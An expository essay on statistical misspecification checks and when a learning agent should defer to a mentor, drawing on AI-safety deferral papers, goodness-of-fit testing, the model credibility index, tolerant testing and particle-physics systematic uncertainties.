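# Decision-relevant misspecification checks: which model failures should make an agent defer

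## Why an agent that defers at every failed test would always defer

A misspecification check is a test that an agent, whether a person, a robot or a piece of software, runs on its own model of the world. The agent compares the data it has collected with the data its model predicts, and if the two disagree badly, it stops relying on the model. AI safety researchers usually propose that the agent should then defer, which means handing the decision to a human or some other trusted decision maker, called the mentor. Deferring takes the mentor's time, and the agent may lose what it could have gained by acting at once.

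Agents need such checks because they choose their models from a limited set of candidate descriptions of the world, called the model class. Realizability is the assumption that this class contains the process that generates the data. When the assumption fails, the class is misspecified, and further learning can only lead the agent to the least bad of its wrong descriptions. Almost every model class in practical use is misspecified to some degree, so a rule of the form "defer when the model fails" would make almost every agent defer.

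### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with exact rules for deferring. At each step the agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every world-model in its class. To choose an action, it collects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected future reward across those models. Raising β adds less probable models to the set, so the worst case gets worse and the agent becomes more cautious.

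This kind of caution discourages exploration, since almost any untried action looks bad under some plausible model. Deferring to the mentor compensates for this. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and computes how much reward that mentor would collect in that world. The agent defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero, which happens when every available plan earns nothing under at least one plausible model.

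Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance at least approaches the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, including catastrophes that no designer thought to describe. If a computer could recognize such an event, E, within the limits the model class allows, then the class contains a model that is identical to the true world until E occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Before E occurs, no data can distinguish this model from the true world, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the model remains in the plausible set, and under it any plan that triggers E has no value, so the agent picks another plan or defers. With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w), the agent never brings about E for the first time by its own choice, where w is the prior probability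 of the true world and c is the ratio of the model's probability to the true world's. If c·w is 0.01, a β of 0.9999 makes this probability at least 99%.

All of this requires realizability, meaning that w is above zero. If the true world is outside the class, w is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The agent's probabilities don't reveal this failure, because they still add up to one. As data come in, they concentrate on whichever wrong models predict least badly, and the "95% plausible" set can shrink to a single wrong model. Taking the worst case over that set is then the same as trusting that model.

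Cohen and Hutter suggest using the set of all semicomputable world-models (roughly, everything a computer program could approximate), which they consider large enough to make the realizability assumption innocuous. Nobody can run the agent with a class that large. They say it is tractable only when the class is very simple, which is when realizability is hardest to believe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the assumption in a successor agent but replaces the worst-case calculation with an imagined large negative reward. This agent yields to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. The paper's limit on the expected number of these safety deferrals is proportional to ln(1/w), which is infinite when w is zero.

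Other lines of work also rely on such assumptions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes realizability as "universally adopted" in the theory it reviews. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general any algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid both outcomes only by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn.

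### Letting the agent test its own model

If realizability may fail, an obvious precaution is to have the agent check whether its data would be surprising under every model it has. The agent can do this without knowing the right model or collecting any extra data.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a check of this sort into a robot arm. The arm carries a cup while a person pushes it to correct its path. The robot tries to explain the pushes by assigning weights to features it knows about, such as the cup's distance from the table or from a laptop. It assumes the person tends to choose movements that serve the weighted features well, and a single number sets how strong that tendency is. Earlier methods fixed that number in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate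 it from each input and use it as the robot's "situational confidence". If someone is trying to keep the cup upright and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, the pushes look inefficient whatever weights the robot considers, so its confidence drops and it learns little from them. For joint tasks the paper also proposes that the robot halt and ask when the most likely confidence value is below a preset threshold for every set of weights.

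In a user study with 12 participants, this method left the robot's motion significantly closer to the desired one when people corrected something outside its hypotheses, and made no significant difference when they corrected something inside them. But the check can miss misspecification. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked. From one starting position, several of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too, and from such a path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. (In later work, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot ask about features that people seem to have neglected, but it chooses them from a list supplied beforehand.) Bobu and colleagues expect more such misses as hypothesis spaces grow richer, because some hypothesis will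 then fit almost any single input. They suggest using more data, and more varied data, to catch these cases, but more data leads to the opposite failure.

### What happens to a fit test as data accumulate

A goodness-of-fit test measures the discrepancy between a model and the data, using a measure the analyst chooses. The p-value is the probability that data generated by the model would show a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed. *Significance testing without truth* (Perkins, Tygert and Ward, 2018) describes how to compute it by simulation. The analyst fits the model, simulates many datasets of the same size from the fitted model, and refits the model to each. The p-value is estimated by the fraction of simulated datasets whose discrepancy equals or exceeds that of the real data. The test rejects the model if the p-value is below the significance level, by convention often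 5%. The significance level is also how often the test rejects a model that is exactly true. Power is the probability that the test rejects a wrong model.

For a fixed false model, the test's power approaches one as data accumulate. Suppose the model is off by δ on the discrepancy measure that the test uses. With n observations, chance alone produces discrepancies of order 1/√n, so the cutoff for rejection shrinks at that rate, while the observed discrepancy settles near δ by the law of large numbers. Eventually the cutoff drops well below δ, and from then on the test rejects almost every time. The same holds for a whole model class if δ is the distance from the truth to the nearest member.

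The argument holds only if δ is above zero on the measure in use. If a test checks only the average, more data won't help it reject a model that gets the average right, even if the model is wrong about everything else. When δ is positive, making it smaller only delays rejection, because halving the error quadruples the data needed to detect it. Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, score a model by the sample size at which it has a 50% chance of being rejected, which they call the model credibility index.

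The statistician Joseph Berkson described the problem decades earlier in *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test* (1938). The chi-square test sorts observations into bins, squares the gap between the observed and expected count in each bin, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. If the model's bin probabilities are wrong by fixed amounts, the total grows in proportion to the number of observations while the cutoff stays the same. Lindsay and Liu quote at length Berkson's claim that a normal curve fitted to any real measurements will fail the test once there are enough observations, on the order of 200,000. Berkson argued that a procedure whose result is known beforehand "is no test at all". Everyone agrees that a large sample is better than a small one, so if the analyst already knows what the test would show on a large sample,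 there seems to be no use in running it on a small one either.

Berkson was generalizing from experience, and there are possible exceptions, such as a well-run lottery, which might match its model for as long as anyone keeps records. For ordinary models of ordinary data, his view is now widely accepted. The statistician Andrew Gelman has written that with enough data he could reject any model he might use, and that the chi-squared test is "a measure of sample size". *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) starts from the same expectation about its own family of models.

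If an agent defers whenever its model fails such a test, the probability that it defers goes to one as its data grow, because its model class is only approximate. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor less as it learns, whereas this one defers more. Giving it a richer model class after each failure only delays the next failure. If the agent repeats an ordinary 5% test after every new observation, even an exactly true model will eventually fail by chance. Sequential tests can correct for that, but they can't prevent a slightly wrong model from failing.

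### A harmless error and a ruinous one

Deferring at every failed test is hard to justify because a failed test often reveals nothing that matters to the decision. Suppose an agent's model gives an event probability 0.50 and the true probability is 0.51. Acting gains 6 if the event occurs and loses 4 if it does not, so the agent should act whenever the probability exceeds 0.40. A two-sided 5% test rejects the model when the observed frequency differs from 0.50 by more than 0.98/√n. At about 9,600 observations that cutoff equals 0.01, the size of the error, and the test rejects half the time. The rejection is correct, since the model is false, but acting is the right choice at both 0.50 and 0.51. Acting on the model therefore has zero regret, meaning no extra loss compared with the best available action, however many observations the agent collects, and every deferral leaves the agent worse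 off.

Now suppose an action gains 10 each time but carries a risk of losing 1,000,000. The model puts the risk at one in a million, so the expected loss is 1 and acting appears to gain 9 on average. The true risk is one in ten thousand, so the expected loss is 100 and the agent loses 90 per action on average. In 1,000 observations, the hazard fails to appear about 90% of the time (0.9999 to the power 1,000 is 0.905). The model predicts a record with no losses, so when that happens it passes the test with the highest possible p-value and the agent keeps acting. If the 1,000 observations were its own actions, the agent has also gained 10,000 and appears successful.

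The test has worked correctly here too. A thousand clean trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any risk up to about 0.3%, but the action stops being worthwhile at a risk of 0.001%. The data therefore cannot show whether the risk is low enough, even though the model passed the test. Gelman says more generally that he does not treat non-rejection as acceptance. Doing so here would be dangerous, because the first evidence against the model may be the disaster itself.

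The two tests have nearly the same power. The figures below assume a 5% significance level, and those for the first example also use a normal approximation.

| Observations | Chance of rejecting 0.50 when the truth is 0.51 | Chance of rejecting one in a million when the truth is one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 63% |
| 40,000 | 98% | 98% |

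Both errors are also tiny by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, at about 0.0002 and 0.0004 nats. A fit test barely distinguishes them, even though one is irrelevant to the agent and the other loses it 90 per action.

Changing the significance level does not help, because it makes the agent defer later in both examples or earlier in both. Suppose the designer lowers the level from 5% to one in a million to avoid needless deferrals. In the first example, the test now has a 50% chance of rejecting the model after about 60,000 observations instead of 9,600, so the needless deferral is only postponed. In the second, one disaster in 1,000 trials is no longer enough to reject the model, and the agent must lose 1,000,000 twice before it defers. Raising the level brings the needless deferrals forward, and the test still cannot flag the dangerous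 model before a disaster occurs. The p-value depends only on the model and the data, not on the numbers that determine what the agent should do (the 0.40, the 10 and the 1,000,000).

The agent needs to know whether its model is actionably wrong, meaning wrong enough that intervening in the decision at hand would do more good than harm. People who work with approximate models in statistics, physics, forecasting, banking and engineering have tried three remedies. The first is to test only the features of the data on which the decision depends. In the first example, that means checking whether the frequency is above 0.40 and ignoring whether it is 0.50. The second is to measure misfit by the loss it causes. The third is to set the alarm threshold by the stakes, so that an agent risking 1,000,000 to gain 10 must have evidence that the action is safe before it acts, instead of acting until it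 has evidence of danger. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 100,000, that agent would have to defer until it had about 300,000 observations without a disaster.

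## Blood pressure readings: how much data it takes to reject a useful model

Lindsay and Liu designed the model credibility index to be a measure of misfit that, unlike a p-value, does not depend on sample size. Their main example is a set of blood pressure readings from 10,529 people in New Zealand aged 35 to 84. They kept only 1,239 women whom they describe as "normal", because readings from the whole group would probably follow a mixture of normal distributions.

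A single normal curve appears to describe these women's blood pressures well. When Lindsay and Liu plotted the sorted readings against the values a normal curve predicts, the points lay close to a straight line except at the two ends, and they think many statisticians would be happy with the model. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected it, with a p-value of 0.0016. This test measures the largest gap, across all blood pressures, between the share of readings at or below a value and the share the fitted curve predicts. The Shapiro-Wilk and chi-square tests also rejected the normal curve.

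### The model credibility index

Hodges and Lehmann suggested in 1954 that analysts test whether the truth lies within a stated tolerance of the model. Lindsay and Liu found it hard to give such a tolerance a simple meaning. Their index, N*, is instead the sample size at which a 5% test rejects the model half the time, and it is infinite if the model is exactly true.

To estimate N*, they treated the 1,239 blood pressure readings as a complete population. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random samples with replacement and ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each. With 100 readings per sample, the test rejected the normal curve 13% of the time, compared with 5% for normally distributed data. With 315 readings, it rejected the curve for 499 of the 1,000 samples, so N* is about 315. It took 695 readings per sample to reach a 90% rejection rate.

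The other tests gave an N* of 220 (Shapiro-Wilk) and 240 (chi-square). The figures differ because each test measures the distance between data and model in its own way, and N* is inversely proportional to the square of that distance. Lindsay and Liu therefore prefer to compare the square roots, which are 17.7, 14.8 and 15.5. For likelihood ratio tests they derive an approximation:

N* ≈ c / (2D)

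Here D is the KL divergence, in nats, from the true distribution to the nearest member of the model class, and c is the value the test statistic must exceed for rejection. The earlier model, which puts a probability at 0.50 when the true value is 0.51, has a D of 0.0002. With c at 3.84, this again gives 9,600 observations.

A model can fit one dataset better than another by this index but worse by a test statistic. Lindsay and Liu compared two tables under the model that rows and columns are independent, one classifying 592 people by hair and eye colour and the other classifying 25,263 cases by income and number of children. The chi-square statistic is 138 for the first table and 569 for the second, both far beyond the cutoff. But N* is 32 for the first and 425 for the second. Independence describes the second table much better, and that table's chi-square statistic is larger only because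 it contains over 40 times as many cases.

Estimating N* takes a lot of data. Drawing with replacement repeats some readings, which makes a sample look less normal than it should. In a simulation where the true rejection rate was 50%, this method gave an average of 66% from datasets of 1,000. Drawing without replacement removed nearly all of the bias, but the estimates still varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Lindsay and Liu think a dataset should be at least roughly ten times as large as N*. The blood pressure dataset has 1,239 readings, only about four times the estimated N* of 315, so the estimate describes these readings well but is a rough guess for the population they came from.

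### A rejection caused by rounding

N* depends on what the test is sensitive to, which can include things nobody cares about. Lindsay and Liu also tested the heights of 2,603 American women, which a national health survey had recorded to a tenth of a centimetre. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject a normal curve (p > 0.10). When they rounded the same heights to whole centimetres, the p-value fell to 0.000.

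A rough calculation shows why. Women's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so about 5.6% of the women share the most common whole-centimetre height. The cumulative share of the data jumps by 5.6 percentage points at that height, while the normal curve rises smoothly, so the two must differ by at least 2.8 points on one side of the jump. With 2,603 readings, a gap of 2.7 points is enough to reject the normal curve at the more lenient of the test's usual cutoffs.

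Rounding changed each height by at most half a centimetre, and someone using the curve to choose a kitchen worktop height would choose the same one with or without it. A trivial failure can therefore be as easy to detect as a serious one. An agent that defers whenever a model fails this test could defer because of how many decimal places its sensor records.

The test can also be too lenient. It is more sensitive in the centre of a distribution than in the tails, where the blood pressure readings depart from a normal distribution. Lindsay and Liu recommend other tests for anyone interested in the tails. That includes a doctor looking for dangerously high blood pressure, for whom an N* of 315 may overstate how good the model is.

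### Keeping a rejected model in use

If samples of 100 readings look normal, an analyst could keep the normal curve and claim only the precision that a small sample would give. Kenney and Gu (2018) turned this idea into a method in *The Adequate Bootstrap*. An ordinary bootstrap draws many samples from the data, each as large as the dataset, and measures uncertainty by how much their estimates vary. The adequate bootstrap draws smaller samples, of the size at which the test rejects half of them. Estimates from smaller samples vary more, so the interval is wider. Kenney and Gu argue that an analyst who had collected only that many observations would have been content with this interval. They say that knowing a larger sample would lead to rejection is no reason to abandon it, because a large enough sample would lead to rejection of any parametric model.

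One test of the adequate bootstrap used simulated datasets of 20,000 values. In each, 98% of the values came from a normal curve whose mean the analyst wants to know, and 2% came from a contaminating source centred, on average, three standard deviations away. This contamination shifts the overall mean by about 0.06, while an ordinary 95% interval typically extends less than 0.02 to either side. The ordinary interval contained the true mean in 131 of 1,000 simulations. The adequate bootstrap's interval contained it in all 1,000, but its median width was 0.57, compared with 0.03 when there was almost no contamination. With a different kind of contamination, which often left the data looking normal, the method's coverage fell to 880 in 1,000 because the test it relies on could not detect the problem.

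Kenney and Gu also use their intervals to criticize N*. They fitted a power law, a curve often used for wealth and other very unequal quantities, to the incomes of 7,984,940 Canadians. Their interval for the exponent, the number the analyst wants, runs from 2.38 to 2.60, whereas an ordinary bootstrap gives 2.486 to 2.491. A good deal of uncertainty about the exponent therefore remains, even though the test needed samples of 4,110 to reject the power law half the time, which sounds like an excellent fit.

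For links to 241 million websites, the corresponding sample size, N*, is 16,530 and the interval is narrow (0.814 to 0.844). Kenney and Gu consider the power law useful here. But an earlier analysis they cite, which covered only the 28,986 most-linked sites, put the exponent at 1.336. A sample of 16,530 sites contains about two of those, so the test has almost no chance of detecting the different exponent among them. Both the high N* and the narrow interval would mislead someone interested in the most-linked sites.

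Other ways of allowing for a wrong model can make the analyst look more certain as the fit gets worse. Davies (2016), in *On p-values*, collects all the normal curves under which the data look like a typical sample, judged by the mean, the spread, the most extreme value and the overall shape. In a set of copper measurements from drinking water, lowering the smallest value from 1.7 to 1.267 milligrams per litre leaves a single combination of mean and spread in the collection. Someone who read the collection as a confidence region would think the mean and spread were known exactly, when the normal model is close to being rejected. Cohen and Hutter's agent faces the same danger when its "95% plausible" set shrinks to one wrong model.

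### The share of the data a model can account for

del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán (2019), in *On approximate validation of models*, measure misfit in a way that is easier to picture. They look for the smallest fraction α for which the true distribution could be a mixture of 1 − α parts model and α parts anything else. To estimate it, they remove or down-weight a fraction of the data, choosing whatever brings the rest closest to the model, and find the smallest fraction at which a test based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap no longer rejects.

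They applied this to the heights of 30,284 American adults. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does not reject a normal curve for the women alone or the men alone, but it rejects a single normal curve for both together, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Removing 6% of the data is enough to make the single curve acceptable. Children aged 2 to 10 require removing 37%, and those aged 11 to 18 only 0.6%. The ordinary test rejects the normal curve in all three age groups, so it does not show that the curve is nearly right for ages 11 to 18 and badly wrong for ages 2 to 10.

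This measure works by removing data, so it can correct for values the model doesn't predict, but not for predicted values that are missing from the data. Suppose a model spreads its predictions evenly between 0 and 1, and the real values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.99. The model is off by only 1%, but removing any fraction short of the whole dataset won't make the data match it, because removing data can't create the missing values above 0.99.

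### Does every model fail eventually?

All these methods assume that enough data will show any model to be wrong. This assumption is safe in nearly all practical cases for a fixed probability distribution or a small family such as the normal distributions. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026) shows that it also holds for a flexible generative model once training has fixed the model's parameters. An analyst can include the uncertainty of the fit in the test, but in the paper's experiments with ensembles of neural networks, the resulting uncertainties were insufficient for large datasets.

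Rejecting one fitted model is much easier than rejecting every model in a flexible class. In *Are all models wrong?*, Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) studied classes of predictors, which are functions that take inputs and return a predicted outcome. They call a class wrong if none of its members achieves zero error. They ask whether a test can establish this from n independent draws from a source, without assuming anything else about that source. A valid test must have a probability of at most α of declaring a class wrong when it isn't, whatever the source.

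The answer depends on the interpolation capacity of the class, N, which is the largest number of observations that the class can always fit with zero error. Müller and colleagues prove that the probability of any valid test declaring the class wrong is at most

α + n²/(2N)

With α = 5% and 1,000 observations, the chance of rejecting a class that can fit 10 million observations perfectly is at most 10%. If the class can fit a billion, the chance is at most 5.05%. A test that ignored the data and rejected at random 5% of the time would also be valid, so in the second case the observations add almost nothing.

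The proof starts with N observations that the class can fit perfectly and treats them as an entire population. Some predictor in the class has no error on this population, so a valid test run on n observations drawn from it with replacement rejects the class with probability at most α. Drawing without replacement gives n ordinary observations from the original source. The two procedures differ only when the first picks the same observation twice, which happens with probability at most n²/(2N). The test therefore rejects the class on real data with probability at most α + n²/(2N).

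More data can help if the class stays the same. With N at 10 million, the formula no longer rules out a valid test beyond about 4,400 observations, and once the class can no longer fit all the data, a valid test always exists. Between those two points, whether a test exists depends on the class. Regression trees with up to 135,000 distinct outputs can fit any 1,000 observations perfectly. But if one of these trees were always right, outcomes could take at most 135,000 values, and 1,000 draws would contain a repeat at least 97.5% of the time. A test can therefore reject the whole class when all 1,000 outcomes are different. For linear predictors with far more inputs than observations, Müller and colleagues show that no similar test is possible across a wide range of data sources.

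A fixed probability model can still be rejected despite these limits, because a model can have the right probabilities without predicting every outcome correctly. For example, no rule can always predict a fair coin toss, but the model "heads with probability one half" can be exactly true.

Given this result, an agent with a flexible class may be unable to establish whether the class contains a better predictor than the one it is using. It can still easily estimate its current predictor's error by testing it on held-out data. If it deferred only on proof that the whole class was inadequate, it might never defer, even when that test showed that its current predictor was poor.

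### What a deferring agent can do with N*

An agent could keep its alarm rate from climbing to 100% by testing fresh batches of a fixed size well below N*, instead of its whole record. If it received blood pressure readings in batches of 100, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would reject about 13% of the batches, however many arrived. If the population then changed so that its distance from the normal curve doubled, N* would fall from 315 to about 79, and the test would reject more than half of the batches. A rise in the alarm rate would therefore be a sign that the model had become worse. The agent would still need some 3,000 readings to estimate N*, and many of its deferrals would be needless.

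The larger problem is that N* doesn't include a loss. Lindsay and Liu say they are interested in description, not prediction, and Kenney and Gu doubt that most scientists could name an acceptable value of the index. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* gets closer to what an agent needs because it classifies errors by their effect on later inferences. It notes that a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap can be too large to be due to chance and still do little harm.

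The table below applies N* and del Barrio and colleagues' measure to the harmless error and the ruinous one from the previous section.

| | 0.50 instead of 0.51 | One in a million instead of one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| N* | about 9,600 | about 6,900 |
| Share of the data the model cannot account for | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average regret from acting on the model | 0 | 90 per action |

N* is nearly the same for the harmless model and the ruinous one, and the harmless model is 200 times worse by del Barrio and colleagues' measure.

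The adequate bootstrap does better because its interval is in units the agent can compare with its break-even point. For the first model, samples of 9,600 give an interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.52, entirely above the break-even probability of 0.40, so the agent can act. For the second, samples of 6,900 give a risk between zero and about 0.04%. Acting stops being worthwhile at 0.001%, which lies inside that interval, so the agent should defer. But this works only if the record contains some disasters. If the agent has seen 1,000 trials without a disaster, no sample drawn from them will contain one either, so the interval runs from zero to zero and the agent keeps acting.

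## Particle physics: testing a model with a stated tolerance

Particle physicists also test a model whose predictions they know to be slightly off, but they try to estimate beforehand how large the error could be. At the Large Hadron Collider, they collide protons and compare what their detectors record with the predictions of the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles and the forces between them. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* that nobody can write the predicted distribution as a formula, so physicists approximate it with simulators, whose settings come from earlier measurements or approximate calculations. When data and prediction disagree, the theory may be incomplete, or the simulator may be wrong.

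In 2019 the CMS experiment at the LHC reported a mild excess of events containing a top quark and its antiquark. According to CERN's *Anomaly at the Threshold*, the excess was about three standard deviations and resembled the signal of a new particle over 400 times as heavy as a proton. Physicists convert p-values to standard deviations of a normal curve, where two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.023 (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026, *VERaiPHY*). With more data the excess passed five standard deviations, and it was largest near the lowest energy at which a top pair can form. A second experiment, ATLAS, then confirmed the excess and rejected its own baseline simulation at over eight standard deviations, a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026, *Observation of a cross-section enhancement near the tt̄ production threshold*).

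The excess is nevertheless consistent with the Standard Model. Theorists had long predicted that a top quark and antiquark could briefly form a quasi-bound state called toponium before decaying. CERN's *Bound state, found state* notes that most simulations left this effect out. The rejection was correct, but taking it as proof of a new particle would have gone well beyond the evidence.

### How physicists allow for simulator error

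Physicists call errors of this kind systematic uncertainties. Collecting more collisions averages out chance fluctuations but doesn't correct a miscalibrated detector or a poor approximation. *Searching for New Physics with the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) lists typical sources, including detector efficiency, energy scale, and the modelling of jets, the sprays of particles that quarks produce. Physicists represent each source in the analysis as a nuisance parameter, a number that shifts the prediction but is of no interest in itself. For example, if the detector overstates the energy of jets by 1%, the expected counts change in many energy ranges at once.

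Separate measurements limit how far each nuisance parameter can plausibly shift. In *Neural-network-powered new-physics searches by predictive goodness of fit*, Lei (2026) states the null hypothesis that the data follow the Standard Model at some value of these parameters. A test therefore rejects this hypothesis only when no plausible combination of shifts explains the data.

Researchers often estimate the size of a systematic error from calibration data, or by changing a modelling assumption and measuring how much the prediction changes. Some of these estimates are supported by little evidence. *Strong Coupling Constant Determination from the new CTEQ-TEA Global QCD Analysis* (2025) describes "two-point" uncertainties, where physicists estimate the error as the difference between two results, such as those from two simulation programs. If both programs contain the same mistake, that difference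 will not reveal it.

Canonero, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of errors-on-errors on the PDF determination from combined HERA data*, ask what happens if the quoted sizes are themselves uncertain. An ordinary fit adds b² to the chi-square total when a nuisance parameter moves by b times its quoted error. They replace this penalty with

(1 + 1/(2ε²)) · ln(1 + 2ε²b²)

where ε is the relative uncertainty of the quoted error. If ε is 0.3, a shift of three quoted errors costs 6.3 instead of 9, so the fit can make large corrections more cheaply. They applied this to measurements from HERA, a collider that fired electrons and positrons at protons. The standard fit has a chi-square total of 1363, where an accurate model with accurate errors would give about 1131, plus or minus 48. In a test meant to find the largest plausible effect of uncertain errors, the total fell only to 1306. The allowance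 explains part of the misfit and leaves a good deal unexplained.

### From a tolerance zone to a tolerant test

Hodges and Lehmann developed the statistical version of this idea in *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* (1954, reprinted 2012), which distinguished statistical significance from material significance. They defined a zone of all distributions within some distance c of the model, and modified the chi-square test so that it rejects only when the data show that the true distribution lies outside the zone.

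Statisticians and computer scientists now study this problem under the name tolerant testing. Let P₀ be the model, P the true distribution and d a measure of the distance between them. The test must choose between two hypotheses:

H₀: d(P, P₀) ≤ ε₀

H₁: d(P, P₀) ≥ ε₁

The tolerance is ε₀, and ε₁ is a larger distance that the test must be able to detect. A valid 5% test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting, whichever distribution within the tolerance produced the data. For distances between ε₀ and ε₁, there is no guarantee about how often the test rejects. An ordinary goodness-of-fit test is the special case in which ε₀ is zero.

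This is an improvement for an agent that defers when its model fails. If the model's error is within the tolerance, the chance of a needless deferral at any one test is at most 5%, no matter how many observations the agent has.

As with an ordinary test, passing proves little when data are scarce. Drug researchers avoid this problem by swapping the hypotheses. To show that two drugs have similar effects, they assume the effects differ by at least a stated amount unless the data show otherwise. An agent following this rule would defer until it had shown its model to be close enough. Kania and colleagues prove that the swapped test needs the same gap between ε₀ and ε₁ as the original, up to a constant factor.

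### What tolerance costs

The amount of data a test needs depends on which measure of distance it uses. Much of the theory uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the total variation distance between the model and the true distribution is 0.01, the model's probability for any event is within one percentage point of the true probability.

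Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cost for data that fall into d categories. In the form that Kania and colleagues give, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a test with n observations needs a gap ε₁ − ε₀ of at least

- d^(1/4)/√n, if ε₀ is below 1/√n;
- d^(1/4) · √ε₀ / n^(1/4), if ε₀ is between 1/√n and √(d/n);
- √(d/n), if ε₀ is about √(d/n).

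With 10,000 categories and a million observations, the formulas give these rough values:

| Tolerance ε₀ | Smallest detectable gap | Smallest detectable distance ε₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A tolerance of up to about 0.001 does not widen the gap, because a million observations are too few to distinguish so small an error from none. Larger tolerances do widen it. At a tolerance of 0.1, the gap is as large as the error in estimating the distance, so an analyst may as well estimate the distance and compare it with the tolerance.

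A test that tolerates small errors needs more data than one that checks for any error. Suppose the model makes all 10,000 categories equally likely, with an expected count of 100 in each, and chance moves each count by about 10. Suppose also that the true probabilities are 2% higher than the model's in half the categories and 2% lower in the rest, a total variation distance of 0.01. Each expected count then shifts by only 2, which is too small to detect in any single category. But the chi-square total over all the categories rises by about 400, compared with a chance spread of about 141, so an ordinary test will usually detect the error. A tolerant test must also work out, at least partly, how much the small errors add up to, which is harder because the noise in each count matters much more.

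The difference in the data required grows with the number of categories, d. For fixed distances, Canonne and colleagues find that an ordinary test needs a number of observations proportional to √d, while a test whose tolerance is half of ε₁ needs a number proportional to d/log d. Increasing the number of categories from 10,000 to a million multiplies the data required by 10 for the ordinary test and by about 67 for the tolerant test.

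### Why the chi-square statistic tolerates so little

Some of this loss comes from the choice of statistic. Kania and colleagues compare two statistics in a simpler setting, where an analyst has d measurements, each equal to the model's error at that point plus normally distributed noise. They define the distance from the model as the sum of the absolute errors. The chi-square statistic sums the squares of the measurements, and the other statistic sums their absolute values.

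With no tolerance, the chi-square test and the sum of absolute values are equally sensitive up to a constant factor. For d measurements, both detect a total error of order d^(3/4) in units of the noise, or about 1,000 when d is 10,000. But the chi-square test keeps that sensitivity only when the tolerated total error is at most of order d^(1/4), or about 10. The sum of absolute values keeps it up to a tolerance of order √d, or about 100, which is the most any test can allow at that sensitivity.

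The chi-square statistic does worse because squaring exaggerates errors concentrated in a few measurements. If one measurement out of 10,000 is off by 20 and the others are exact, the squared errors add up to 400. They also add up to 400 if every measurement is off by 0.2, although the total error is then 2,000. The distribution of the chi-square statistic depends only on this sum of squares, so it is identical in the two cases. A 5% chi-square test that tolerates a total error of 20 will therefore detect the evenly spread error of 2,000 at most 5% of the time.

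The sum of absolute values rises by about 19 in the first case and 159 in the second, while its random spread is about 60. A test based on this sum, with its threshold set to tolerate a total error of 20, detects the evenly spread error about 75% of the time.

This ranking holds for a tolerance on the sum of absolute errors. If the analyst instead measured distance by the square root of the summed squares, both errors would have a size of 20 and the analyst would have no reason to treat them differently. The choice of distance determines which errors count as equally bad, so an analyst who picks the chi-square test out of habit has already made part of that decision.

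### Who sets the tolerance

Hodges and Lehmann left the size of the zone to the analyst's judgment. Their only guidance, which Lindsay and Liu quote, is that choosing c raises problems like those of choosing the alternative at which a test should have a given power. In Canonne and colleagues' test, the user specifies the distance to detect instead of the tolerance, and the test tolerates as much error as the number of observations allows. This is convenient, but the tolerance then depends on the size of the dataset, which has no bearing on how much error is acceptable.

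Physicists can do better because they know something about where their errors come from. Kania and colleagues consider a simulator whose total variation distance from the true Standard Model prediction is at most r. With n recorded collisions, once r exceeds 1/√n, the smallest detectable departure from the theory is proportional to √r/n^(1/4). In that range, halving r lowers this threshold as much as recording four times as many collisions.

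A limit on total variation simplifies what experiments do. Nuisance parameters let the prediction move only in ways that a known source of error could produce, whereas a total variation limit permits any error within the limit. The physicists' approach is stricter, and so more sensitive, but it makes no allowance for a source that nobody listed. Toponium was missing from the baseline simulation, and no adjustment of the listed sources could make up for its absence. Adding toponium creates the opposite risk, because a generous allowance for it could hide new physics. *New physics in toponium's shadow?* (2025) finds that the data remain compatible with a contribution from new physics in addition to toponium.

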